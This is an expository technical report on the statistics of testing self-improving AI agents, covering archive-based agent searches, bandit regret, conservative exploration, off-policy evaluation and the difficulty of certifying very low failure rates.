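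Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to keep weak agents, and a rule that required improvement at every step would have rejected both. But a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so either dip could be noise. Their other evidence is that the final score was only 23% when each new agent had to build on the latest working one, and 39.7% when the highest scorer was always the parent. These figures compare whole search procedures, so one trial is a complete run. The only repeat runs they report are three runs of the full method on Polyglot, so the archive's advantage is plausible but its size is uncertain.

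One search on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing an agent on 60 of the benchmark's tasks at $350, or nearly $6 per task. At that price, the 1,540 pairs needed to confirm one two-point gain would cost about $18,000, almost as much as the entire search. On Polyglot, where testing on 60 tasks cost $5 with a cheaper model, the same number of pairs would cost about $260. Neither benchmark has that many tasks.

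### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues assigns one task at a time and chooses after each result whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one.

It chooses agents by *Thompson sampling*. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution of plausible success rates based on the agent's results so far, then picks the agent with the highest number. After s successes and f failures, this is the Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which has a mean of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f) and narrows as results accumulate. For an agent with no results, all numbers from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so it beats an agent with 60 successes and 40 failures in about 40% of draws. After ten straight failures, it would almost never win. The system therefore tests agents whose success rates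 are uncertain and soon stops using trials on bad ones. As the budget runs out, it narrows all the distributions further to concentrate on the leading agents.

The system chooses which agent to test based on each agent's own results, and which agent to modify based on the pooled results of each agent and all its descendants. Pooling adds no information until some descendants have results. The system creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of task runs so far. This rule comes from work on infinitely-armed bandits. It allows about 55 agents after 800 runs and 220 after 8,000, an average of only 15 and 36 runs per agent.

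With 800 task runs, the system raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, which is two tasks fewer. On Polyglot, the system reached 30.5% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%. All the Polyglot percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the set had 59 tasks and the lead was again two. The difference in computing time is much clearer. The system used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Part of this reduction comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

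A longer search with 8,000 runs on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version. If the two versions disagreed on about a fifth of tasks, that gain would only just pass a paired test at the 5% level. The final agent solved one more task than the best human-designed agent using the same model, which scored 39.6%.

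The case for judging agents by their descendants is also less secure than it first appears. The correlations with later success, 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, give more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.51, only slightly better than the 0.44 and 0.41 of the two older methods. On Polyglot it rises to 0.87, which is far better than the older methods.

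Thompson sampling also assumes that an agent's results come from a fair sample of tasks. Because the system ran tests in parallel and easy tasks finished first, agents with few results looked better than they were. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks and then do worse. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

The theorem that links the system to the Gödel machine doesn't limit such errors. It assumes repeatable trials, proofs that use none of the budget, and a fixed amount of budget per modification. It also assumes that the machine has access to its utility function and remaining budget, and that it can keep only the current parent or its newest child. Under these assumptions, the true descendant measure equals the expected final score after choosing an agent, which is what the Gödel machine maximises. The measure is defined by the best descendant,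 but the real system estimates it by averaging over descendants, and the theorem gives no bound on the difference.

### Judging an edit before running it

Thompson sampling can't distinguish between two untried edits, since both start from the same distribution, but the edited code can help predict which will do better. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses a language model to read the code of two agents and predict which will do better, without seeing any tasks or results. The language model compares each new agent with up to ten strong agents. A Bradley–Terry model then gives every agent a strength θ such that agent i beats agent j with probability θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j), and the system uses the ranking to decide which agents to modify and which to test first.

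One comparison by the judge costs $0.044 and a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6, so ten comparisons cost less than a tenth as much as one test. Among 50 agents, the judge's ranking correlated with the ranking by Polyglot score at 0.68 when the judge read the full code and at 0.40 when it read only the edits.

On TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, Fu and colleagues ran one search with the judge and one without. They then tested selected agents three times on all 89 tasks.

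| Agent | Score on 50 search tasks | Average in full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 | 36.7% |
| Highest search score, with judge | 19 | 28.1% |
| Highest search score, without judge | 19 | 29.2% |

The two agents with the highest search scores seemed to have improved by ten points, but neither had improved at all. The judge had found that one agent's main new feature was switched off by default. The judge's first choice gained 7.5 points, but this is less than two standard errors if each run counts as a separate trial, and it comes from a single search. The judge was also a stronger model than the one running the agents, so the system wasn't relying only on its own judgement.

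Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, replace the judge with a linear equation that predicts an edited agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the edit. At the start of each run, they test 96 edits on 16 tasks, four times each, and fit the equation to the results. In each of the next 24 steps, the system proposes eight edits and tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

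The predictions were weak, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, but they can still be useful. The best of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the edit with the highest prediction out of eight, with a correlation of 0.25, would therefore give a true gain about 0.36 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the true gains of edits had a standard deviation of two points, this would add about 0.7 points per step.

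Darzi and colleagues ran each method twelve times with the same number of task runs, 8,496 on HumanEval+ (a version of the HumanEval programming problems) and 9,280 on Polyglot. The first comparison method is a simplified version of Huxley-Gödel selection, and the second uses their formula without the information about the edit. The table gives scores on tasks that the search hadn't used.

| Model and benchmark | Start | Edit prediction | Huxley-Gödel selection | Parent's score only |
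|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 28.4% | 25.7% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 60.4% |

With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the information about the edit added 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.0. The prediction method led Huxley-Gödel selection by 1.9 points, but the interval ran from −0.9 to 4.7, so the lead could be due to chance. The prediction method had the highest average in all four settings, which favours it slightly. It used 86% of its HumanEval+ budget on calibration and tested only 24 further candidates, while Huxley-Gödel selection tested 176. A longer search could use the same calibration for more candidates, if the formula remained accurate as the agents changed.

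Another way to raise the yield is to give the proposer better evidence. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can study two of its own failures together, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. Suppose a task depends on eight parts of an agent's code and one is faulty. After one failure, the agent has a one in eight chance of guessing the faulty part. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a repair more likely in a simplified model where each part is either right or wrong and the comparisons are sound.

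In the experiments, a Qwen model's score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, a gain far too large to be luck. But we can't tell from this gain what fraction of the proposed modifications were improvements, which we need to know for the cost calculation. The system also gives extra weight to tasks that earlier agents failed. This helps it find weaknesses but makes an agent's score harder to compare with one from a random sample of tasks.

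### What the searches guarantee

Unlike PACE, TRUST and the Statistical Gödel Machine, none of these five systems limits the probability or share of false acceptances. Wang and colleagues prove theorems about an idealised version of their system, as do Liu and colleagues. Darzi and colleagues report intervals that compare search methods across runs, rather than each edit with the version it replaces.

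An archive makes this less serious than in a system that overwrites itself. A useless edit wastes trials, but earlier versions remain available, and the system adopts nothing until it picks a final agent. It can then test that agent once against the original on tasks that played no part in the search. The total gain from many edits is much easier to detect than the gain from any one. For a rise from 14.2% to 30.7%, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, running both agents on about 50 fresh tasks would be enough if the new agent failed on only 4% of tasks that the old one solved. This test would confirm that the final agent is better, but not show which edits helped.

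## What trials cost when performance counts

A longer test on real customers makes the final choice more reliable, but it also loses more successes because the weaker version handles more tasks.

### Two kinds of regret

*Cumulative regret* is the expected number of successes lost over T tasks because the system didn't use the best version from the start. If version i's true success rate is Δ_i below the best, every task it handles adds Δ_i:

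R_T = Σ Δ_i × E[number of tasks given to version i]

*Simple regret* is the gap between the best version and the one chosen when the trials end. It ignores losses during the trials, which *cumulative regret* adds up. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with medicine and cosmetics. Patients in a trial for a severe disease need a cure themselves, so cumulative regret matters. A company comparing formulas for a skin cream cares only about the one it will sell.

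If the system in the running example splits 100,000 tasks equally between the two versions, it loses 1,000 successes and then picks the wrong version less than once in a hundred billion times. If it gives each version 4,600 tasks and uses the apparent winner for the rest, it loses about 123 successes on average, but it picks the wrong version 1.8% of the time.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Take a rule whose cumulative regret grows no faster than a constant times some function ε(T) on every problem with right-or-wrong scores. For any three or more options with different success rates below 100%, there is a constant D and an ordering of the options such that

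expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(T))

where Δ is the gap between the best two. (The theorem mentions the ordering because a rule that always picks the first option is sometimes right by luck.) A rule with low cumulative regret soon gives up on an option that keeps failing. Now and then the best option fails on all of its few trials, and the results then look the same as those of a bad option. The best rules for cumulative regret have ε(T) = ln T, so their simple regret can't fall faster than some power of T, while equal division makes it fall exponentially. This is a result about long runs. For small or moderate numbers of trials, Bubeck and colleagues found that rules designed for low cumulative regret can also make the better final choice.

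### Test, then commit

The simplest rule gives each of two versions m tasks and then uses whichever had more successes for the remaining T − 2m. The textbook *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) calls it explore-then-commit. The test loses mΔ successes whichever version is worse. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of choosing the wrong version afterwards is at most exp(−mΔ²), so

R_T ≤ mΔ + TΔ × exp(−mΔ²)

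One more trial of each version adds Δ to the first term and takes about TΔ³ × exp(−mΔ²) off the second. These balance when

m = (1/Δ²) × ln(TΔ²)

For a two-point gap and a horizon of 100,000 tasks, this is about 9,200 trials of each version. If the candidate is worse, the test loses about 184 successes. If it is better, the system gains about 1,800 successes compared with never trying it. The gain would be 2,000 if the incumbent handled no tasks during the test. The table gives the same calculation for other gaps.

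| True gap | Suggested trials of each version | Successes lost if the candidate is worse | Most it could gain if better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 690 | 69 | 10,000 |
| 2 points | 9,200 | 184 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 23,000 | 230 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 points | 36,700 | 183 | 500 |
| 0.3 points | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The suggested number falls to zero when TΔ² = 1, that is, when the gap is 1/√T. For the two-point gap, this happens at a horizon of 2,500 tasks.

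The formula minimises an upper bound, though, and the true optimum is a shorter test at long horizons. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, derive the best test length for normally distributed scores. With the variance of the running example, their formula gives about 4,600 trials of each version at a horizon of 100,000. That is half the number above, and it cuts the expected loss from 187 successes to 123. At a horizon of 2,500, an exact calculation gives an optimum of about 380 trials of each version instead of none, but that test loses only eight fewer successes on average than tossing a coin, which would lose 25.

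So a small gap at a short horizon may justify a brief test, but not one large enough to establish that the gap is real. At a gap of 1/√T, choosing the better version gains at most √T successes, or 50 in this case. The conventional test, with a 5% false acceptance rate and 80% power, would need about 2.5 × T trials of each version, which is several times the number of tasks available.

The rule does not favour the incumbent. It is the naive rule from the beginning of the report, which adopted 44% of useless candidates, but it is the right rule here. With 6,360 trials of each version, picking the apparent winner loses about 139 successes on average when the candidate is two points better. Requiring significance at the 5% level loses about 476, because this candidate fails the test a fifth of the time. Adopting a candidate with zero gain loses no successes. A stricter bar is therefore justified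 only by harms that the score doesn't measure, such as code that becomes harder to understand with every useless change.

### Stopping early, or never committing

If the tester knows the size of the gap but not which version is better, Wald's test avoids about half of this loss. In the example, with the threshold that Garivier and colleagues use, the test ends when one version leads by about 54 successes. This takes 2,700 trials of each version on average and loses about 63 successes.

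Even this rule can be improved, because it commits to one version permanently and can't switch if that version's early results were misleading. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule chooses again before each task. It calculates the highest success rate that is still plausible for each version given the results so far, and it gives the task to the version with the highest of these rates. A version with few trials has a wide range of plausible rates, so the rule still tries it from time to time.

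Garivier and colleagues prove that, for scores with variance 1, the lowest achievable regret approaches the following multiples of ln T/Δ as the horizon grows.

| | Fixed-length test, then commit | Test with early stopping, then commit | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | not possible | 4 | 2 |

Committing to one version therefore doubles the regret in the long run. But a rule that never commits requires the system to keep both versions ready. A system that did this for every change would soon be maintaining many old versions to avoid losing a few dozen successes per change.

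### How the loss grows with the horizon

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best possible when the gaps are fixed. Their theorem, which the lecture notes *bandit theory part i* (2016) restate, covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem of a given class. It excludes rules that do well on one problem only by ignoring the others, such as always using the first version. For the rest,

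liminf (as T → ∞) of R_T / ln T ≥ Σ Δ_i / KL_i

The sum is over the inferior versions, and KL_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of version i's scores from those of a version just as good as the best. The logarithm comes from the earlier argument about identifying the best version, where the number of trials grows with ln(1/δ). Here the error probability δ has to be about 1/T, because wrongly dismissing the best version would lose successes in proportion to T.

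In the example with the candidate ahead, KL is 0.00098, so the formula requires about 11,800 uses of the incumbent at a horizon of 100,000, which would lose 235 successes. However, the formula is only a long-run limit and can be far too high for a real horizon. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) reports that algorithms that attain the limit in the long run had regret below it at every horizon tested. The table above can also be far too high. Its first entry, for the best fixed-length test, implies a loss of 474 successes in the running example, nearly four times the real figure.

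Logarithmic growth in regret assumes a fixed gap between the options. Another theorem lets the gap depend on the horizon T, and shows that for any rule and any T of at least K, there are K options on which the regret is at least a constant times √(KT). At 100,000 tasks, with the best fixed-length test for each gap, the expected loss is about 45 successes for a gap of ten points, 123 for two points, 148 for one point, 105 for 0.3 points and 45 for 0.1 points. The loss is greatest when the gap is a few times 1/√T, because the system detects much larger gaps quickly and loses little by choosing wrongly when the gap is much smaller.

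With a hundred times as many tasks, the loss at the two-point gap rises only from 123 to about 300, roughly in line with the logarithmic law. The largest loss over all gaps rises tenfold, to about 1,500, and occurs at a smaller gap of about 0.1 points. A tester therefore has to plan for the loss to grow with the square root of the number of tasks, unless they know roughly how large the gains are and can rely on logarithmic growth.

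### What the tester expected beforehand

These calculations evaluate how a rule performs for a fixed gap. A Bayesian tester instead starts with a probability distribution for the gain, perhaps based on earlier proposals, and calculates the *value of information*, which is how much a test would improve the expected result after subtracting what is lost by running it.

Suppose the gains of proposed changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points. Over a horizon of 100,000 tasks, knowing a change's true gain without running any trials would add about 800 successes. The best fixed-length test uses about 4,400 trials of each version and adds 650. Over a horizon of 2,500 tasks, the best test uses 340 trials of each version and adds only seven successes. These figures are close to the earlier ones.

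The two accounts differ when the tester has reason to be sceptical. If the average proposal loses one point and the standard deviation is still two, about 31% of proposals are improvements. When the horizon is shorter than about 4,900 tasks, no fixed-length test with equal numbers of trials is then worth running, and the system should keep the incumbent. By symmetry, if the average proposal gains one point, the system should adopt the proposal untested below that horizon.

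With 100,000 tasks, the sceptical tester would run 3,700 trials of each version, adopt the candidate if it led by more than 0.3 percentage points, and gain about 250 successes on average. A test at the 5% significance level would require a lead of 1.75 points. The Bayesian rule adopts a candidate that is no better than the current version about 40% of the time, because adopting one loses no successes.

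The Bayesian answer depends on how accurate the starting distribution is. The obvious source is a record of past proposals, but the measured gains of accepted changes are exaggerated, and a system that modifies its own proposer changes the distribution it is estimating. The 1/√T rule needs no such record. With either method, T should include every use the change will affect, including those by copies of the system and by later versions that keep the change. A gain of 0.1 points isn't worth establishing for a system that will handle 10,000 tasks, but it may well be for one that will handle ten million.

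### Never falling far below the incumbent

A rule can have low regret over a year and still do badly in its first week. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time, because it needs the cash to operate. They require that at every time t

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the incumbent's expected reward per task and α is the share the company can afford to lose. Each use of the incumbent earns slightly more than this minimum, which builds up a budget of αμ₀ per task. Experiments spend the budget.

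The obvious method is to use the incumbent until the budget covers the worst possible experiment and then explore freely. This multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀). Conservative UCB, the method that Wu, Shariff and colleagues propose, alternates between the two instead. It asks an ordinary UCB rule which version to use next and works out a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that choice. If the estimate is negative, it uses the incumbent. For K alternatives, its regret is of order

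√(TKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret, so safety adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying the total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid an extra cost of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only at the end.

In the running example with α = 1%, the system must average at least 69.3%. Since nothing is known about the candidate at first, the system has to assume the candidate's first trial will fail, and the incumbent must handle 99 tasks to offset that failure. The candidate gets more tasks as the pessimistic estimate of its success rate rises. With a margin of three standard errors, to allow roughly for continual checking, the incumbent has to handle about 2,400 tasks before the candidate no longer needs the budget. The incumbent would handle that many in an ordinary test anyway, so the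 1% limit mainly delays the candidate. A looser limit of 10% requires only about 70 tasks, but a limit of 0.1% requires about 31,000, nearly a third of the horizon, and loses over 600 successes if the candidate is really better.

The simulations in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) show the same tradeoff. Ordinary UCB sometimes violated the performance constraint, while the conservative methods never did but had somewhat higher regret. One variant, which has to meet the constraint only at scheduled checkpoints, fell below the required level between checkpoints.

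The guarantee is weaker in two situations that a deployed system is likely to meet. If the rewards of the alternatives can change arbitrarily, the proven bound on the extra loss of reward rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)², and Wu, Shariff and colleagues leave open whether a better method exists. If actions have lasting effects, returning to the incumbent may not rebuild the budget immediately, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. For example, a warehouse robot that has left shelves disordered will do worse than usual for a while even under its old program.

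### Paying for each switch

Switching between versions can be slow. A server that keeps both in memory can alternate almost instantly, but a factory line may need hours to reconfigure. When scores are independent, this delay hardly matters, because the system can run the incumbent for m tasks, then the candidate for m tasks, and switch back only if the candidate did worse.

Keeping regret low is much harder if the general level of the scores drifts. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) study an adversarial setting where an opponent fixes all the losses (the reverse of rewards) in advance, and each switch adds as much loss as the worst possible result on one task. They prove that regret then grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, compared with √T when switching adds no loss.

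The proof constructs a sequence in which the losses of all options rise and fall together while one option stays slightly lower. A player who keeps using the same option sees mostly the shared movement. The player can detect the gap only by comparing losses before and after a switch, and each switch gives very little information. For a gap of ε, the player needs roughly 1/ε² switches to find the better option, or risks losing εT by staying with the wrong one. If each switch counts as one unit of loss, the two totals are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 2,150 for 100,000 tasks, compared with 316 for √T.

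*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settles the logarithmic factors. For two options, the regret grows like (T/ln T)^(2/3), slightly more slowly than T^(2/3). The standard method divides time into blocks and uses one option throughout each block. Gan's method switches up to four times at random moments within a block and gives most weight to the results just before and after a switch, when the common movement has had the least time to change the scores. A tester can apply this idea whenever switching needs to be limited, although the theorem doesn't show how large the saving would be at a practical horizon.

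Austhof and Reyzin, in *A Model for Optimizing Recalculation Schedules to Minimize Regret*, model a system that improves by rebuilding itself from the data collected so far, when each rebuild takes substantial resources. A version built from t tasks falls short of the ideal by about 1/√t on each later task, and before the first rebuild the system loses the maximum on every task. If the system handles T tasks and can rebuild only once, the best time is after about T^(2/3) tasks, and the total shortfall, or regret, is of the same order. For T = 100,000, that is after about 2,150 tasks. With two rebuilds, the best times are after about 720 and 19,300 tasks, and the regret falls to order T^(4/7), or about 720. Rebuilding each time the amount of data doubles takes only about 17 rebuilds and reduces the regret to order √T, the same as rebuilding after every task. The model assumes that more data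 always makes the next version better and that the kind of task never changes, so it can help decide how often to update but doesn't replace testing each update.

### Judging a candidate from the incumbent's records

The tester can avoid all these losses if the incumbent's past behaviour is enough to estimate how well the candidate would have performed. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is possible if the incumbent chooses its actions partly at random and records their probabilities.

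For each recorded task, the tester calculates an *importance weight* w, which is the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions divided by the incumbent's. Actions the candidate favours count for more, and the average of w × score is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected score. The average of (w − 1) × score estimates its gain over the incumbent. Both estimates require that the incumbent sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. A candidate with a new tool does not meet this condition, because the incumbent has never used the tool.

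The difficulty is the variance of the weights. Imagine that each task consists of H separate decisions, and that at each one the incumbent chooses the usual action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, while the candidate divides its choices 80% to 20%. The weight for one decision is then 0.89 or 2, and its average square is

0.8²/0.9 + 0.2²/0.1 = 1.11

The weights for successive decisions multiply, so the average squared weight for a task with H decisions is 1.11^H. This is about 8 for 20 decisions and 194 for 50. If the scores are nearly unrelated to the weights, the variance of the estimated gain is about 0.7 × (1.11^H − 1).

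| Decisions per task | Recorded tasks needed to detect a two-point gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 78,000 |
| 50 | 2.1 million |

For a single decision, using old records is less demanding than a live test, which would need 6,360 trials of each version, but records alone soon become useless as tasks get longer. A language model makes a separate random choice for each word or part of a word, so even one paragraph contains more than 50 decisions. With just 20 decisions, a task's weight can reach 2²⁰, or about a million, so a few rare tasks can dominate the average, which also makes the normal approximation behind the table unreliable.

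*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses the reliability problem by calculating a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected reward instead of a single estimate. The same researchers' *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) turns this idea into an acceptance rule. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the incumbent's own performance, the rule limits the risk of adopting a harmful candidate without requiring a live trial of it.

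The paper also describes a version that repeats the process to make successive improvements. It originally stated that the total error probability over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, which is again the union bound. With δ = 5%, it reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

### What a regret bound promises

A bound on expected regret limits only the average across runs, and individual runs can be much worse. The best fixed-length test in the running example loses 123 successes on average, but about 98% of runs lose 91, while the remaining 1.8% end with the wrong version and lose about 1,900. Some theorems, including the one for Conservative UCB, instead limit the regret with high probability.

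The bound holds for every environment in a stated class, such as all those with independent scores between 0 and 1 whose distributions never change, but not necessarily outside it. A bound on Bayesian regret is weaker in one respect. Bayesian regret also averages over environments, so it can be low even if the rule does badly in an unlikely one.

Regret also compares a rule only with a fixed set of options. If every candidate is worse than the incumbent, a rule can have almost no regret while the system makes no progress. The bound also doesn't count what the system might have gained from a candidate that nobody proposed.

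Finally, the standard theorems assume that a bad trial lowers only its own score and leaves every option as good as before. Later gains can then make up for the 184 successes lost in testing a weak candidate. The assumption fails if a single trial can do damage that the system can't undo.

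## Rare failures and irreversible harm

A candidate can have a higher average score than the incumbent and still be dangerous. It may fail disastrously once in 50,000 tasks, which a test of ordinary length will probably not reveal. It may also do damage that the system can't undo. Extra trials help to find rare failures, but testers often can't run enough of them, and each one risks causing irreversible damage.

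### What a clean record shows

Suppose a version causes a disaster with probability p on each task, independently of other tasks. It completes n tasks without a disaster with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a disaster, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The confidence level means that a version with a higher disaster rate would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty.

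In the running example, 1,540 pairs are enough to detect the two-point gain. If the candidate causes no disaster in those trials, the rule shows only that its disaster rate is below about 1 in 500, so it could still cause nearly 200 disasters in 100,000 tasks. Suppose the incumbent never causes a disaster and each disaster does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary failures. A disaster rate of 1 in 50,000 would then cancel the candidate's whole gain. Ruling out that rate takes 150,000 trials without a disaster, nearly a hundred times as many as detecting the gain.

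Safe versions often fail tests that allow no disasters. Showing that the disaster rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, and even a version ten times safer has a 26% chance of at least one disaster in those trials. Allowing one disaster raises the number of trials needed to about 47,400, and allowing two raises it to 63,000. The tester has to choose how many to allow before starting, as with any test of fixed length.

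The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the tasks the system will meet in use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds for failure-free tests, allowing for the assessor's doubts about independence.

### Comparing two small failure rates

Suppose the incumbent causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks and the candidate causes half as many. With a 5% false acceptance rate and 80% power, the standard sample-size formula gives about 371,000 trials of each version. On average, the incumbent would cause about 37 disasters in its trials and the candidate about 19, so a test on real tasks would cause about 56 disasters to show that the candidate is safer.

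The test needs enough trials for the incumbent to cause about 37 disasters, however rare they are, because disasters provide nearly all the information. If the incumbent's disaster rate were one in a million, each version would need 37 million trials. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of trials needed. At the original rate, about 134,000 pairs of trials are enough if the candidate prevents half of the incumbent's disasters and never causes a new one, but this is the most favourable case.

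### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would be far too few for a reliable estimate.

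Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even if aircraft meet a requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation estimate for self-driving cars follows from the rule of three. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

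Littlewood and Strigini also give a Bayesian version of the argument. If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees the software run for time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running another thousand without failure. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, or have good reasons for confidence before testing starts.

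Engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the failures they had already repaired. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to experimental data on six programs. For one program, the curve reached the required rate only after the removal of 23 bugs, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

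The most frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing such a fault brings almost no benefit and may introduce a worse one. They report that reliability eventually stops improving in some large systems because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. A self-modifying system that already fails very rarely could reach the same point.

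Fast simulation can help if the real system works slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for one failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But someone still has to check whether each answer was right. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back on the pair's earlier paper and reports that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had moved to whether the simulation and the program that judges its results are correct.

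### How much evidence carries over to a new version

The current version of an AI system may have completed a million tasks without a disaster, but a proposed replacement starts with no record of its own. If none of the earlier evidence counted toward the new version, nobody could ever show that a system that changed itself daily was very safe, but counting all of it would credit even a dangerous new version with a million clean tasks.

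Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, look for a defensible position in between. They ask the assessor for a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as the probability c that the new version is no worse than the old one. Among all the probability distributions consistent with those beliefs, they then choose the one that predicts the worst reliability. If the old version's failure rate is exactly p, the new version's expected failure rate before any tests can be as high as

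c × p + (1 − c) × 1

because nothing rules out a new version that always fails if it is worse than the old one. With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 99%, this comes to about 1 in 99, or a hundred times the old rate. The remaining 1% of doubt accounts for nearly all of it.

Even a few failure-free trials of the new version lower this bound sharply, because a version that nearly always fails would have failed in them. The table applies the same method to an old version with a known failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

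| Clean trials of the new version | Worst expected failures per 10,000 tasks, if 99% sure it is no worse | If 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

A lot of evidence can therefore carry over if the 99% is justified. That figure is hard to justify for a self-modifying system, because the obvious support for it is a good record of past changes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who knows only that all n previous attempts succeeded should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% would take 98 earlier changes that did not make the system less safe, and confirming this for each one would require the same enormous tests.

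Littlewood, Salako and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to start with the assessor's beliefs about the old version and update them with the new version's test results, even when the new version is certain to be better. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old version fails once in 10,000 tasks and a 10% chance that it fails once in ten. If the same beliefs applied to the new version, 1,000 clean trials would practically rule out the higher failure rate, leaving an expected rate of 1 in 10,000. But if the change improved the bad case from one failure in ten to one in a thousand, the bad case would be harder to detect. A version that bad survives 1,000 trials 37% of the time, so the expected rate after 1,000 clean trials would be about 1.4 in 10,000.

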